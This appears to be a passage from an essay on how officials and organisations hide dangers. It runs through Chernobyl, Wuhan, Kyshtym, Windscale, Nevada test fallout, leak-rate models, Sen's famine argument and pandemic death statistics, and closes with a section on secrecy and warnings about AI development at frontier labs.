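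Chernov and Sornette think people routinely hide things at work without serious consequences. If the operators of Fukushima had retired the plant in February 2011, a month before the earthquake, the world might never have learned how much safety data the Japanese nuclear industry had falsified. They also mention disasters that apparently involved no conscious concealment, such as the crash of a Concorde. Their work is good evidence that warnings get lost in similar ways in many countries, including democracies, but it doesn't show how often a lost warning leads to a catastrophe.

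### What the designers of Chernobyl's reactor knew

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design with two dangerous faults. One involved the cooling water, which absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the nuclear reaction going. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. Other effects normally outweighed this one, but they might not when the operators had pulled most of the control rods out.

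The other fault was in the control rods, which slow the reaction when operators lower them into the core. The rods had graphite sections at their ends. As a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. The emergency rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in. An operator who pressed the emergency button could therefore make a power surge worse for a few seconds.

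Some Soviet specialists knew about these faults. At the Politburo (1986) session of 3 July, the nuclear scientist Valery Legasov said that the reactor's weak spot had "been known for 15 years". The physicists Shlyakhter and Wilson write in *Chernobyl* that specialists discovered the problem with the rods in 1983 at Ignalina, another Soviet station, but nobody changed the operating procedures. A similar reactor near Leningrad had partly melted in 1975.

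Viktor Bryukhanov, the director of Chernobyl, told the Politburo that the plant's staff had never heard about the accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant, even though one of their own reactors had a serious accident in 1982. The rules required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but on the night of the explosion there were between six and eight. Bryukhanov said he had not known the reason for the rule.

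The Ministry of Medium Machine Building had designed the Chernobyl reactors, and the Ministry of Energy ran the station. Leonardson's (2020) review of Adam Higginbotham's book *Midnight in Chernobyl* describes how the ministry that designed the reactors covered up defects to save money and classified its failures as top secret. Its officials eventually came to believe their own claims that the reactors were safe.

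This arrangement undermined shared fate because the designers who knew about the reactor's faults did not have to work beside it. The operators did not know how dangerous it was, though they had the most to lose from an explosion, and two of the men in charge of it that night died.

It is less clear how much the Politburo knew. According to Chernov, the designers hid the defects from it. But the leaders had also helped create a system in which critics kept quiet. In 1979 the reactor's chief designer, Nikolai Dollezhal, had publicly questioned building nuclear stations near cities. In *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*, Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev (1986) recorded Gorbachev complaining that "they gagged" Dollezhal. Another Politburo member explained in July 1986 that the ministries had considered Dollezhal's warnings unfounded. Those warnings, though, were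 about the location of the stations, not about the control rods.

### What Moscow learned, and what it told the public

The explosion happened at about 1:24 a.m., during a turbine test. Less than two hours later, according to Leonardson, Bryukhanov told Moscow that there had been a fire but that everything was under control. Officials repeated this all the way up to Gorbachev.

Bryukhanov may have lied, as both Leonardson and Chernov believe. But Boris Shcherbina, the head of the government's investigation, told the Politburo that local officials had not immediately understood the situation and had no rapid system for measuring radiation. The journalist Vladimir Gubarev gave a harsher account in a secret letter to the party's Central Committee. He wrote that radiation levels in Pripyat, the town beside the station, were clear within an hour, but local authorities could do nothing without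 orders from Moscow. Some people near the reactor evidently knew enough to raise the alarm, whether or not Bryukhanov believed what he was saying.

The false picture did not last long. In the Politburo notes for Monday 28 April, Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov recalls that Saturday's information had been "more or less calm" until Shcherbina and the energy minister reached Chernobyl. Moscow then decided to evacuate Pripyat, and by Monday all but about 5,000 of the town's 45,000 residents had left.

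After that, Soviet leaders could no longer blame their subordinates for misinforming them. They still had to decide what to tell everyone else. The head of the KGB, the secret police, remarked that few people knew about the accident. Gorbachev wanted to make an announcement quickly. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the radioactive cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted a statement that would not cause too much anxiety or panic. The risk of exposure helped persuade the leaders to admit the accident, but not to be frank about the danger.

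When Scandinavian authorities detected radiation from Chernobyl and started asking questions, Tass, the Soviet news agency, denounced Western propaganda. In July, Gorbachev asked why "we" had first heard about the cloud from the Swedes. Yuri Izrael, the head of the weather service, replied that he had informed the Ukrainian government on the Saturday morning. The Belarusian party leader said that Belarus, where much of the fallout landed, had not received the information.

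The public learned even less. On the day of the accident, the KGB sealed instruments at an institute in Kiev that were registering higher radiation. Kiev's May Day parade went ahead, and the government assured people that the radiation posed no long-term danger. On 8 May the health ministry raised the permitted dose for the population to ten times the old limit, and to fifty times in special cases. By 12 May, more than 10,000 people were in hospital for examination or treatment. The journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya, who later obtained the secret records, believes the new limits explain why hospitals then began sending so many of them home. The records are consistent with this, but it is her inference.

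Some of this secrecy probably harmed people's health. Cows that graze on contaminated grass pass radioactive iodine into their milk, and the iodine collects in the thyroid gland of anyone who drinks it. In early May, private citizens in south-eastern Belarus appealed to children not to drink milk. According to Shlyakhter and Wilson, the authorities stopped the appeals because they might cause panic. A warning would have been easy to give, and children could have acted on it immediately.

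Legasov gave a more sympathetic explanation. When Wilson asked him in 1987 why the authorities had kept the Chernobyl accident secret from Kiev for several days, he said that officials should not confuse people by telling them about something the officials did not yet understand. This is a reasonable argument for waiting a few hours, but not for removing about six pages on contamination in Belarus and Russia from the report that Soviet experts took to an international meeting in August 1986. The government also kept the rest of the report secret at home, so foreigners could read more about the accident than Soviet citizens.

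### How much of the disaster did secrecy cause?

At the August meeting, Soviet experts told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the operators had caused the explosion by breaking rules in an unlikely combination. The agency's advisers found this plausible. But Soviet investigators had told the Politburo in July that the reactor also had serious design flaws. Legasov, who led the delegation, said afterwards that he had not lied at the meeting but had not told the whole truth.

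The IAEA's advisers revised their account of the Chernobyl accident after two Soviet committees produced new evidence. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) gives much more weight to the reactor's design and to poor communication between designers, operators and regulators. The agency's director general called the poor communication a critical factor. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* also attributes the accident to poor design and to operators who did not know the test could make the reactor explode, though it adds that they broke the rules.

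The design had the more direct effect. With properly designed rods, the emergency shutdown would not have added power, and the operators' mistakes might only have ruined the test. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, made this argument in Nuclear Engineering International. He wrote that explaining the fault to the operators would not have been enough, because the reactor should have met its own safety standards. Dyatlov had an interest in blaming the designers, but he was right that people should not have to operate a reactor whose emergency shutdown can make it explode.

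However, secrecy helps explain why the faults were still there in 1986. After the explosion, investigators quickly proposed changes to the existing reactors, such as keeping more rods in the core and using more enriched fuel. These changes would make the stations less economical but did not require a new reactor. If the designers had been open about the earlier accidents, engineers could have made the changes years before, and operators would have known why the minimum number of rods mattered.

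The Politburo might have done nothing even if it had known about the faults, because the country needed the electricity. Even after the explosion, the investigators recommended finishing six RBMK reactors already under construction, with additional safety measures. This suggests that fully informed leaders would have kept the reactors running but repaired them, which might have been enough to prevent the explosion.

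Shlyakhter and Wilson attribute the Chernobyl accident to bad design, bad management and bad communication. They call it inevitable, which is too strong, since they also point out that improving any one of several things can prevent an accident. Nobody can say how much secrecy contributed to the explosion, but Chernobyl probably meets the conditions for catastrophe-enabling deception. Most of the secrecy that allowed the explosion came from the designers, while the government's later secrecy added to the harm from the fallout.

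### Wuhan and China's reporting system

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a national system for reporting infectious diseases. Hospitals supplied the data, and health officials in Beijing were supposed to spot an epidemic early enough to stop it. Leonardson, citing a *New York Times* investigation from March 2020, writes that Chinese officials had called the system world-class and immune from meddling. It seemed to work in 2013, when China stopped an outbreak of bird flu, but it failed when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019.

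Leonardson blames local officials, who used the secret police to suppress bad news that might have angered their superiors and gotten them fired. On this account, doctors and officials in Wuhan knew about the outbreak before Beijing clearly understood it, and the public knew the least. Talwar and colleagues also blame local delays.

There is more dispute about what Beijing knew and when. Leonardson also writes that China carried on at the national level for weeks as if nothing was happening. During those weeks, the central government may still have been misled by false reports from Wuhan, or it may have known that the disease was spreading and deceived the public itself. Both could be true at different times, as they were at Chernobyl. Beijing itself kept silent about SARS, which is a reason not to assume that it was innocent this time.

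Leonardson, a CIA analyst using a pen name, wrote the review in the first months of the pandemic and warned that the full story of Wuhan would take many years to emerge. The evidence that the reporting system failed is therefore stronger than the evidence on how to divide the blame between Wuhan and Beijing.

### Can leaders build their own channels?

A leader who knows that subordinates hide bad news can look for another source. The officials who flew to Chernobyl corrected Moscow's understanding of the accident within about a day. Some people hope that honest AI advisers will also keep leaders informed. If these sources usually work, leaders who are themselves exposed to a danger will usually find out about it, and the incentive argument recovers much of its strength.

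In 2007 and 2008, Chernov trained managers at RusHydro, a Russian company with more than 50 hydroelectric stations. A senior manager told him privately that headquarters could not trust the stations' reports, so the company's security service was gathering information separately. In August 2009, part of a turbine broke loose at the company's largest station, flooded the turbine hall and killed 75 workers. The station's managers had known for months that the turbine was vibrating abnormally but had not told headquarters, and the security service had missed the problem.

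A second reporting channel helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose headquarters learns of 40% of serious faults from its managers. A second channel that independently catches 40% would raise the total to 64%. But if both channels depend on the same technicians noticing a fault and daring to mention it, the second may add almost nothing.

China's reporting system probably had this weakness. It was supposed to bypass local politics, but it still needed data from hospitals, and local officials could pressure hospital staff. One success and one failure are too few to show how reliable the system was, but they suggest that a channel can work in an ordinary outbreak and fail in the one that matters most, when local officials have the strongest reason to interfere.

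Even independent observers can't inform leaders well if they don't understand what they see. A security officer may notice that a manager is lying about money, but he is unlikely to know which vibrations will destroy a turbine. Chernov notes that the KGB's agents at Chernobyl only added to the Politburo's confusion, and concludes that leaders have to give scientists and experienced staff a reason to speak freely. Leaders can also receive too many warnings. According to Chernov, frequent unconfirmed alerts before the 2012 flood in the Russian town of Krymsk made it harder to recognise the real danger.

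The engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Chernov quotes, argues that punishing people for mistakes makes them reluctant to report problems, and that organisations should try to fix the causes of mistakes. The field epidemiologists in the survey by Talwar and colleagues would probably agree. Encouraging people to report problems could also work better than surveillance, because it gives those who understand the danger a reason to describe it accurately.

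But leaders do not always want to hear about a danger. Chernov found that managers often had little interest in keeping records of risks, because after an accident investigators would learn from the records that the managers had known and done nothing. Leaders who would die in a catastrophe have a stronger reason to want the truth, but only if they already suspect that something is wrong.

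## Whether hidden dangers come out in time, and sooner in democracies

Exposure deters officials from hiding a danger only if they expect it, and it saves lives only if it comes early enough. By the time the Infected Blood Inquiry reported in 2024, most of the patients had died. Many people expect democracies to do better than dictatorships, because reporters and opposition parties can look for official secrets without going to prison. The evidence partly supports this, though much depends on what the government is hiding.

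### Three nuclear secrets

In the autumn of 1957, the Soviet Union and Britain had serious accidents eleven days apart, both at plants that made plutonium for nuclear bombs. The United States tested about a hundred nuclear bombs in the open air in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. All three governments spread radioactive material over farmland and had to decide what to tell the people who lived there.

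| | Kyshtym (Soviet Union) | Windscale (Britain) | Nevada tests (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people heard at the time | No official explanation | There had been a fire, and local milk was unsafe | Tests were taking place, and the fallout was harmless |
| When the government released the main facts it had withheld | 1989 | 1988 | Internal records in the late 1970s, national dose estimates in 1997 |
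| Main cost of the secrecy | Villagers handled contaminated crops | The public did not learn who was to blame | Children drank contaminated milk |

The Soviet accident happened on 29 September, when a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals after its cooling failed. The plant's workers lived in a closed city that did not appear on maps, so the accident was named after nearby Kyshtym. Brown, in *The Kyshtym Explosion*, writes that farmers in 87 villages kept harvesting while a "gray rain" of fallout came down. The next day soldiers in protective suits told them to bury their crops, and children helped with their bare hands.

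The authorities evacuated the three worst-contaminated villages within ten days. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* estimates that people in the most contaminated settlements had by then received 650 to 1,300 milligrays of external radiation, and the upper end of that range can cause radiation sickness. The authorities took up to 250 days to evacuate some villages further away.

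Thousands of people knew that something had gone wrong. About 3,000 workers left the plant in the following months, and its managers spent 11 million roubles on reassuring residents of the closed city. Foreign governments knew too. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, quotes a CIA report from May 1958 that mentions Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 but helped keep it secret from the public, because the news could have damaged the new nuclear industry and raised questions about Hanford, the American government's plutonium site.

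The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev revealed the accident in 1976. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* describes how he then worked out its scale from Soviet ecological papers that happened to mention contaminated lakes. American experts did not believe him. In 1979 a group writing in *Science* called an explosion of this kind "most improbable", arguing that engineers could easily make the cooling reliable. The Soviet government admitted the accident in June 1989. Tass, its news agency, said the government had kept it secret because it happened at a military plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

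Researchers who later studied the exposed villagers attributed only 27 of their 1,426 cancers to the accident, and some of those would have occurred even if the government had been completely open. But the secrecy also did harm in other countries, where engineers stored similar waste. Some experts still thought 22 years later that such an explosion could hardly happen.

At Windscale, in north-west England, a reactor caught fire on 10 October 1957. Officials announced the fire the next day and within a few days banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland because of the risk from radioactive iodine. The government was much less open about the causes. An official inquiry had criticised the way the Atomic Energy Authority ran the plant, but the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, published only a shortened account that put more of the blame on the operators. He was trying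 to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared that the full report would make the Americans doubt British competence. The government released the full report in 1988.

The British government hid from the public where the blame lay for the Windscale accident for 30 years, and the Soviet government did the same after Kyshtym for 32. But families near Windscale knew within days not to drink the milk, while villagers near Kyshtym had to guess why soldiers were burying their crops. United Nations University's *Stages of crisis management* cites the Windscale secrecy as evidence that a country's political system probably makes little difference after an accident, because the people responsible play down the damage and withhold data wherever they are. This is about right for blame, but wrong for the information people needed to protect themselves.

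Americans living downwind of the Nevada tests did not get such a warning, although they lived in a democracy. The Atomic Energy Commission both ran the tests and judged whether they were safe, and it told residents not to worry about fallout. It did warn the makers of photographic film, who had complained in 1951 that fallout was fogging their products. Parents could have protected their children just as easily by switching to powdered milk for a few weeks after each test, because the iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Congress ordered a study in 1983, and in 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the iodine would cause between 10,000 and 75,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer, most of them treatable.

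The courts did not uncover the danger in time either. Utah ranchers who lost thousands of sheep in 1953 sued the government, but the judge ruled against them. In 1982 the same judge found that government officials had deceived him, but an appeals court overturned that ruling.

However, the American public did learn enough to help stop the open-air tests. Independent scientists could measure some of the fallout, and a group in St Louis collected children's milk teeth to track radioactive strontium. Public alarm helped produce the treaty of 1963, under which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, about 16 years before congressional hearings examined the commission's internal records. Public knowledge of the danger helped prevent further fallout, but only after children had drunk contaminated milk.

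### How fast secrets leak

Three cases cannot show how long a typical secret lasts. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate it. Grimes wanted to show that some conspiracy theories are implausible, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the formula applies equally to officials who hide a danger. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, explains how it works:

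1. Let p be the chance that any one person who knows the secret gives it away in a particular year, deliberately or by accident.
2. If N people know, the chance that all of them keep quiet for the year is (1 − p)^N.
3. The chance of at least one leak that year is therefore φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.
4. Treating φ as a constant rate, the chance of a leak within t years is L = 1 − e^(−φt).

Grimes estimated the leak rate, p, from three American scandals, assuming that each secret had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. One was PRISM, the National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors observed Black men with syphilis and withheld penicillin long after it was known to work. The third was the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests. The PRISM figures, 30,000 people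 who knew and six years before exposure, give the lowest rate, about four leaks a year for every million people who know. The FBI figures, 500 people and six years, give a rate about 60 times higher.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on which rate is right:

| | 50 people know | 10,000 people know |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years, lowest leak rate | 0.2% | 33% |
| Within 30 years, lowest leak rate | 0.6% | 70% |
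| Within 10 years, highest leak rate | 11% | Over 99% |
| Within 30 years, highest leak rate | 31% | Over 99% |

A small group can therefore expect to go decades without a member leaking its secret. Even a large group might keep a danger secret until the harm occurs. If 10,000 people know about a danger that will cause a catastrophe in five years, the chance that one of them reveals it before then is only 18% at the lowest rate. If 50 people know, the chance is 6% even at the highest rate.

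The original paper contained a mathematical error. For groups that shrink as their members die, Grimes's graphs wrongly showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment by nmrqip (2016) on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. The formula in Grimes (2016), *Correction*, adds up the changing risk over the whole period instead of applying the final year's risk throughout. The results for groups of constant size, including those in the table, did not change.

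The data are a bigger problem. In the discussion that nmrqip started, another reader objected that three cases were not enough to estimate a general value of p when one gave a figure more than 50 times the other two. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that Grimes could only choose secrets that had come out. Nobody knows how many never did, so p may be too high.

But to be generous to the conspirators, Grimes also counted everyone who worked for the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM, which lowers the estimate of p. If only 300 of the 30,000 knew, each of them was about a hundred times as likely to talk as Grimes assumed. The two errors work in opposite directions and nobody can measure either, so the formula is more useful for comparing secrets than for predicting when one will come out.

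Hagen raises another objection that matters more for hidden dangers. Grimes assumes that a single leak exposes a secret, but people may not believe the leak or may have no power to act on it. Workers and villagers, for example, knew of the Kyshtym accident almost immediately, and the CIA heard of it within a year, but American experts rejected Medvedev's account after he published it. The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals, yet the study continued for about 25 years after penicillin had made it indefensible. Hagen also points out that a conspiracy can succeed even if it comes out later, as long as the secret lasts until the conspirators have what they want.

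### Sen on famine and the free press

Amartya Sen's work on famine tests more directly whether dangers come out sooner in democracies. Sen argued that no famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with regular elections and a free press. He thought famines were usually easy to prevent because they tend to affect a small part of the population, and a government can stop most deaths by giving the poorest people work or cash so they can buy food. Whether a government acts in time depends mainly on whether it knows about the danger and cares about it.

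In this argument, elections give rulers a reason to prevent famine even though they would not starve themselves, since voters and opposition parties will punish a government that lets people starve. Newspapers add to this pressure, and they also tell the government where people are hungry, which its own officials may be afraid to do.

Sen's main contrast was between India and China. Bengal had a terrible famine in 1943 under British rule, but India has had no famine on that scale since it became independent in 1947 and adopted democracy. China had the worst famine in recorded history during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to collectivise farming and industrialise rapidly. Estimates of the deaths vary widely, and Sen used about 30 million. The government kept its disastrous policies for about three years. No opposition party could challenge them, and newspapers printed the same inflated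 harvest figures that misled Beijing. Sen liked to quote Mao's admission in 1962 that without democracy the leadership would not understand what was happening at lower levels.

Critics of Sen have offered counterexamples. The Indian state of Bihar declared a famine in 1967, though people still dispute how many died. People starved under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, and Niger's president denied that there was a famine, saying his people looked well fed. Defenders of Sen can reply that these crises were small beside China's or that these democracies did not function well. Both replies are reasonable, but together they make the claim hard to refute, because a defender can always dispute how severe the famine was or how well the democracy functioned.

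Another objection is that democracies tend to be richer, and rich countries rarely have famines. Comparing places within one country reduces this problem. In a 2002 study of Indian states, the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found that state governments gave out more food and disaster relief after crop failures and floods where more people read newspapers and elections were more competitive. States with more newspaper readers could still differ in other ways. But the result supports Sen's explanation as well as his conclusion, because all the states had the same national constitution.

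The weaker version of Sen's claim therefore seems right. Elections and a free press make a government much less likely to let a large famine continue for years, though people may still starve.

### Counting deaths and growth

Famines are rare, so researchers have also looked for lies in routine statistics. During the COVID-19 pandemic, autocracies reported fewer deaths than democracies, and some scholars concluded that autocracies had controlled the disease better. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, tested whether autocracies were instead hiding deaths. For each country and month from March 2020 to December 2021, they compared the official number of COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. A government can leave COVID-19 off death certificates more easily than it can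 hide the deaths altogether.

The gap between the two numbers is not all deception. Some people died because hospitals were full, and poor countries missed many cases because they tested little. Neumayer and Plümper adjusted for differences in infection rates, age, vaccination, income, restrictions and the effectiveness of government. In the 93 countries with reliable figures for total deaths, the gap was wider in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic by 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people each month. In a country of 50 million people, this would be 6,350 extra unreported deaths a month. (The paper gives a total of 57,150 for such a country over the whole period, but at that rate it would take only nine months to reach this total, and the data cover 22.)

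When Neumayer and Plümper expanded their sample to 158 countries by adding those whose total deaths the World Health Organization (WHO) had to estimate, the effect shrank by about two fifths. Part of the reason may be that the WHO bases its estimates partly on official COVID-19 figures, so a government that hides deaths also lowers the estimate that could be used to expose it. Turkey avoided the comparison by no longer publishing its total deaths.

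Neumayer and Plümper acknowledge that they cannot prove any particular government meant to mislead people, though they make an exception for Belarus, whose government never reported more than 11 COVID-19 deaths in a day before mid-August 2021. They consider its figures an obvious fabrication. Other governments may simply have used a narrow definition of a COVID-19 death. That could be an honest choice, but it is also an easy way to spin the figures without inventing any.

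Annaka's (2021) study of 108 countries, *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases*, qualifies this result. Democracies no longer reported significantly more deaths than autocracies once Annaka accounted for how much economic data each government usually published. Moving from a fairly secretive government (25th percentile) to a fairly open one (75th percentile) raised reported deaths by about 36%. This suggests that a secretive democracy may report deaths no more reliably than an equally secretive dictatorship.

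But democracy may be part of why a government publishes its data. If elections make governments more open, and openness leads them to report deaths more honestly, then comparing only equally open countries hides this effect of elections. Annaka also adjusted for the number of confirmed cases, which governments can manipulate too. So the study is better evidence that openness matters than that elections don't matter.

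The honest countries do not seem to have had more deaths because of their honesty. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) looked at 80 countries in 2020 and found fewer excess deaths in those that scored higher for democracy. However, only ten of the 80 were authoritarian, and the study could not include countries that did not count their dead.

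Governments also exaggerate good news. The economist Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night, which increases as an economy grows. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martínez concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%. At 35%, an autocracy whose economy grew by 2% a year would report 2.7%, and after 20 years its economy would look about 15% larger than it was.

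The pattern remained after Martínez adjusted for many differences between autocracies and democracies that might affect how much light a given amount of production creates, such as the amount of heavy industry. The exaggeration also matched governments' incentives. In poor countries, it appeared after they had become too rich to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest loans and no longer had a reason to look poor. Overstated growth is not itself a hidden danger, but inflated harvest figures, a similar lie, helped to cause a famine.

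### Why democratic leaders may still lie more

These findings don't necessarily contradict Mearsheimer, who expects leaders to exaggerate foreign threats more often in democracies. Martínez, like Neumayer and Plümper, studied figures about conditions at home rather than claims about foreign enemies.

The difference probably comes from who can check the claim. In a democracy, doctors, local registrars and independent statisticians help to count the dead, and newspapers can question the official figure, so a health minister who invents one runs a serious risk of exposure. A president who lies about another country's secret weapons programme runs a much smaller risk, because the evidence is held by intelligence agencies that work for him. He also needs public support for a war more than a dictator does, which can make the lie more useful to him.

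Neumayer and Plümper offer a similar explanation for COVID-19. They think democratic and autocratic governments both want their policies to look successful, but autocrats have more control over health agencies and the press, and depend less on keeping the general population healthy. On this account, democratic leaders are no more honest than autocrats, and would probably also deceive the public about deaths if they had the same opportunity.

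This also helps explain what happened with fallout from American nuclear tests. In the early 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission controlled most of the measurements and played down the danger for years. Once outsiders could test teeth and milk themselves, the official reassurances became much less convincing. Mearsheimer's selected cases are weaker evidence than these statistics, but the two are compatible. Citizens of a democracy have good reason to trust the official death rate, but less reason to trust their government's account of a secret threat.

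### What elections and a free press miss

All three nuclear secrets involved weapons programmes, where even a democracy gives officials legal power to withhold information and punish people who reveal it. This power has legitimate uses, but it also lets officials hide mistakes when knowing about them would not help an enemy. Macmillan's government wanted to hide the poor management at Windscale from its American allies, and so had to hide it from the British public as well. It did not need to hide it from the Soviet Union.

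Reporters also depend on official sources more than Sen's argument suggests. United Nations University observes that the media rarely uncover a large industrial accident themselves. The press was free in the United States and Japan, but reporters there did not know what to ask about two nuclear accidents. After a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, journalists were questioning the operating company within hours. An official later explained that he had not mentioned the release of radiation because nobody had asked him about it directly. In 1981 the operator of a plant at Tsuruga in Japan did not disclose how serious a leak was until someone detected radiation in a nearby bay six weeks later.

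Slow harms are difficult for a different reason. Famine makes the news, and voters can see who is failing to feed the starving. A thyroid cancer may appear decades after a child drank milk contaminated by fallout, and no doctor can tell whether the fallout caused that particular case. By then the officials responsible have usually retired. Sen recognised this limit in his own work. He and the economist Jean Drèze pointed out that India's democracy had prevented famines but tolerated constant malnutrition and poor health care. They calculated that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more excess deaths every eight years than China's famine had caused in total.

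Elections also do little for people who cannot vote in them. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped heavy fallout on the island of Rongelap. American officials evacuated the islanders but let them return in 1957, assuring them that the island was safe. The islanders left again in 1985 because they feared the contamination. They could never vote in American elections, so no politician in Washington risked losing office over how they were treated.

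Sen's mechanism works best for a disaster that starts small. The first deaths in a famine warn everyone else, and the government still has weeks or months to send food. If a danger has not yet hurt anyone, journalists have no victims to interview and statisticians have no excess deaths to count. The public then depends on the few people who know about the danger, and by Grimes's formula, the smaller the group, the more likely it is to keep a secret.

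## How open companies and governments have been about the dangers of AI

A new AI model can be dangerous before its release, when only the company's staff and a few invited testers know what it can do. Elections and a free press offer little protection at that point, so what the public learns depends largely on what the staff and testers choose to disclose.

### Why an AI project might stay secret

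Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that the leaders of the most advanced AI project would hide it. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected them to wait longer with AGI, and meanwhile to use it to automate their own research and build more powerful systems.

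The leaders of an AI project would fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder to catch up, and a government that might stop them. Kokotajlo compares them to the managers of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Those managers worked hard to hide the project from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut off the money. They succeeded, but they failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, and Stalin ended up knowing more about it than American legislators did. Kokotajlo expects that China's government will likewise know what is happening in an AI project while the American public doesn't.

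Kokotajlo does expect a few American officials to know. If the project's leaders kept the President ignorant, a whistleblower could alarm the White House into shutting them down. If they had already asked the President to help keep the technology from China, he would probably treat the same whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was safe, and their bosses would want to believe that it was. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that it would ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations until they were satisfied that it would not. Kokotajlo expects AI developers to settle similar questions with "fewer calculations and more speculation".

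In the earlier inequality, these leaders' private gain from silence, *G*, is very large, and shared fate may not deter them at all. If a leader thinks publicity would only make less careful rivals hurry, he believes silence lowers the chance of disaster. Δ is then negative, and his fear of dying gives him a reason to keep quiet. He also has little to fear from leaks. At the highest leak rate Grimes estimated, the chance of a leak within nine months is under 1% with 50 insiders and about 8% with 500. But AI researchers may be more talkative than the government employees in Grimes's cases.

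Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their best internal test scores, explain publicly why they think their systems are safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models they use internally. He used to oppose such openness because he thought it would speed up the race, but he now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. His argument is more convincing for foreign governments with good spies than for other American companies, which probably know less about each other than the Soviet Union knew about the atomic bomb. A competitor could still learn from published test scores which line of research to copy.

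Part of his prediction has come true. In November 2026 the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the Prime Minister about AI that helps build its successors. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers therefore risk finding out late what AI can do.

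But OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the institute figures on how much of their own research AI had taken over. Anthropic's model, Claude, did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's researchers each managed AI agents that did nearly six working days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Kokotajlo thought leaders would want to hide this kind of progress. However, much of the data came from the companies' internal estimates, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. His prediction can't be fully tested until a company has AGI, and if he is right, the public won't know at the time that the company has it.

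### The charge that companies exaggerate

Other critics accuse AI companies of publicizing dangers for their own benefit. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts them with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives draw attention to dangers that don't exist yet so that politicians worry less about existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. The talk of extinction also suggests that only the companies can control such powerful systems.

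Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and several other executives publicly asked for a pause in developing language models, but none of them paused. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 had not mentioned the collapse of society among the risks of AI.

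This shows that the warnings may have been useful to the companies. They were threat inflation only if the executives thought the danger was smaller than they said, and Kayser-Bril has no evidence about what they privately believed. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. If every other dangerous industry did the same, one explanation for the AI companies' warnings is that some of their executives mean what they say.

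In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio responds to the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. He argues that companies profit by ignoring a risk that everyone bears, as fossil fuel companies did with the climate. He says the technology lobby has deflected or weakened legislation in many countries, and that people worried about present harms and those worried about future ones both want regulation. He also cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. Most of these researchers did not run AI companies, so marketing cannot easily explain their answers.

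If the warnings were a strategy, they had not worked on everyone. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose authors campaign to stop the development of superhuman AI, describes what they heard from politicians in Washington. It quotes an adviser who thought in June 2025 that most members of Congress did not believe the companies were really working on superintelligence. Many policymakers assumed that the companies had their systems under control, while people in the industry assumed that regulation would solve the problem. Google's chief executive openly called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as it grew, and his statement apparently changed very little.

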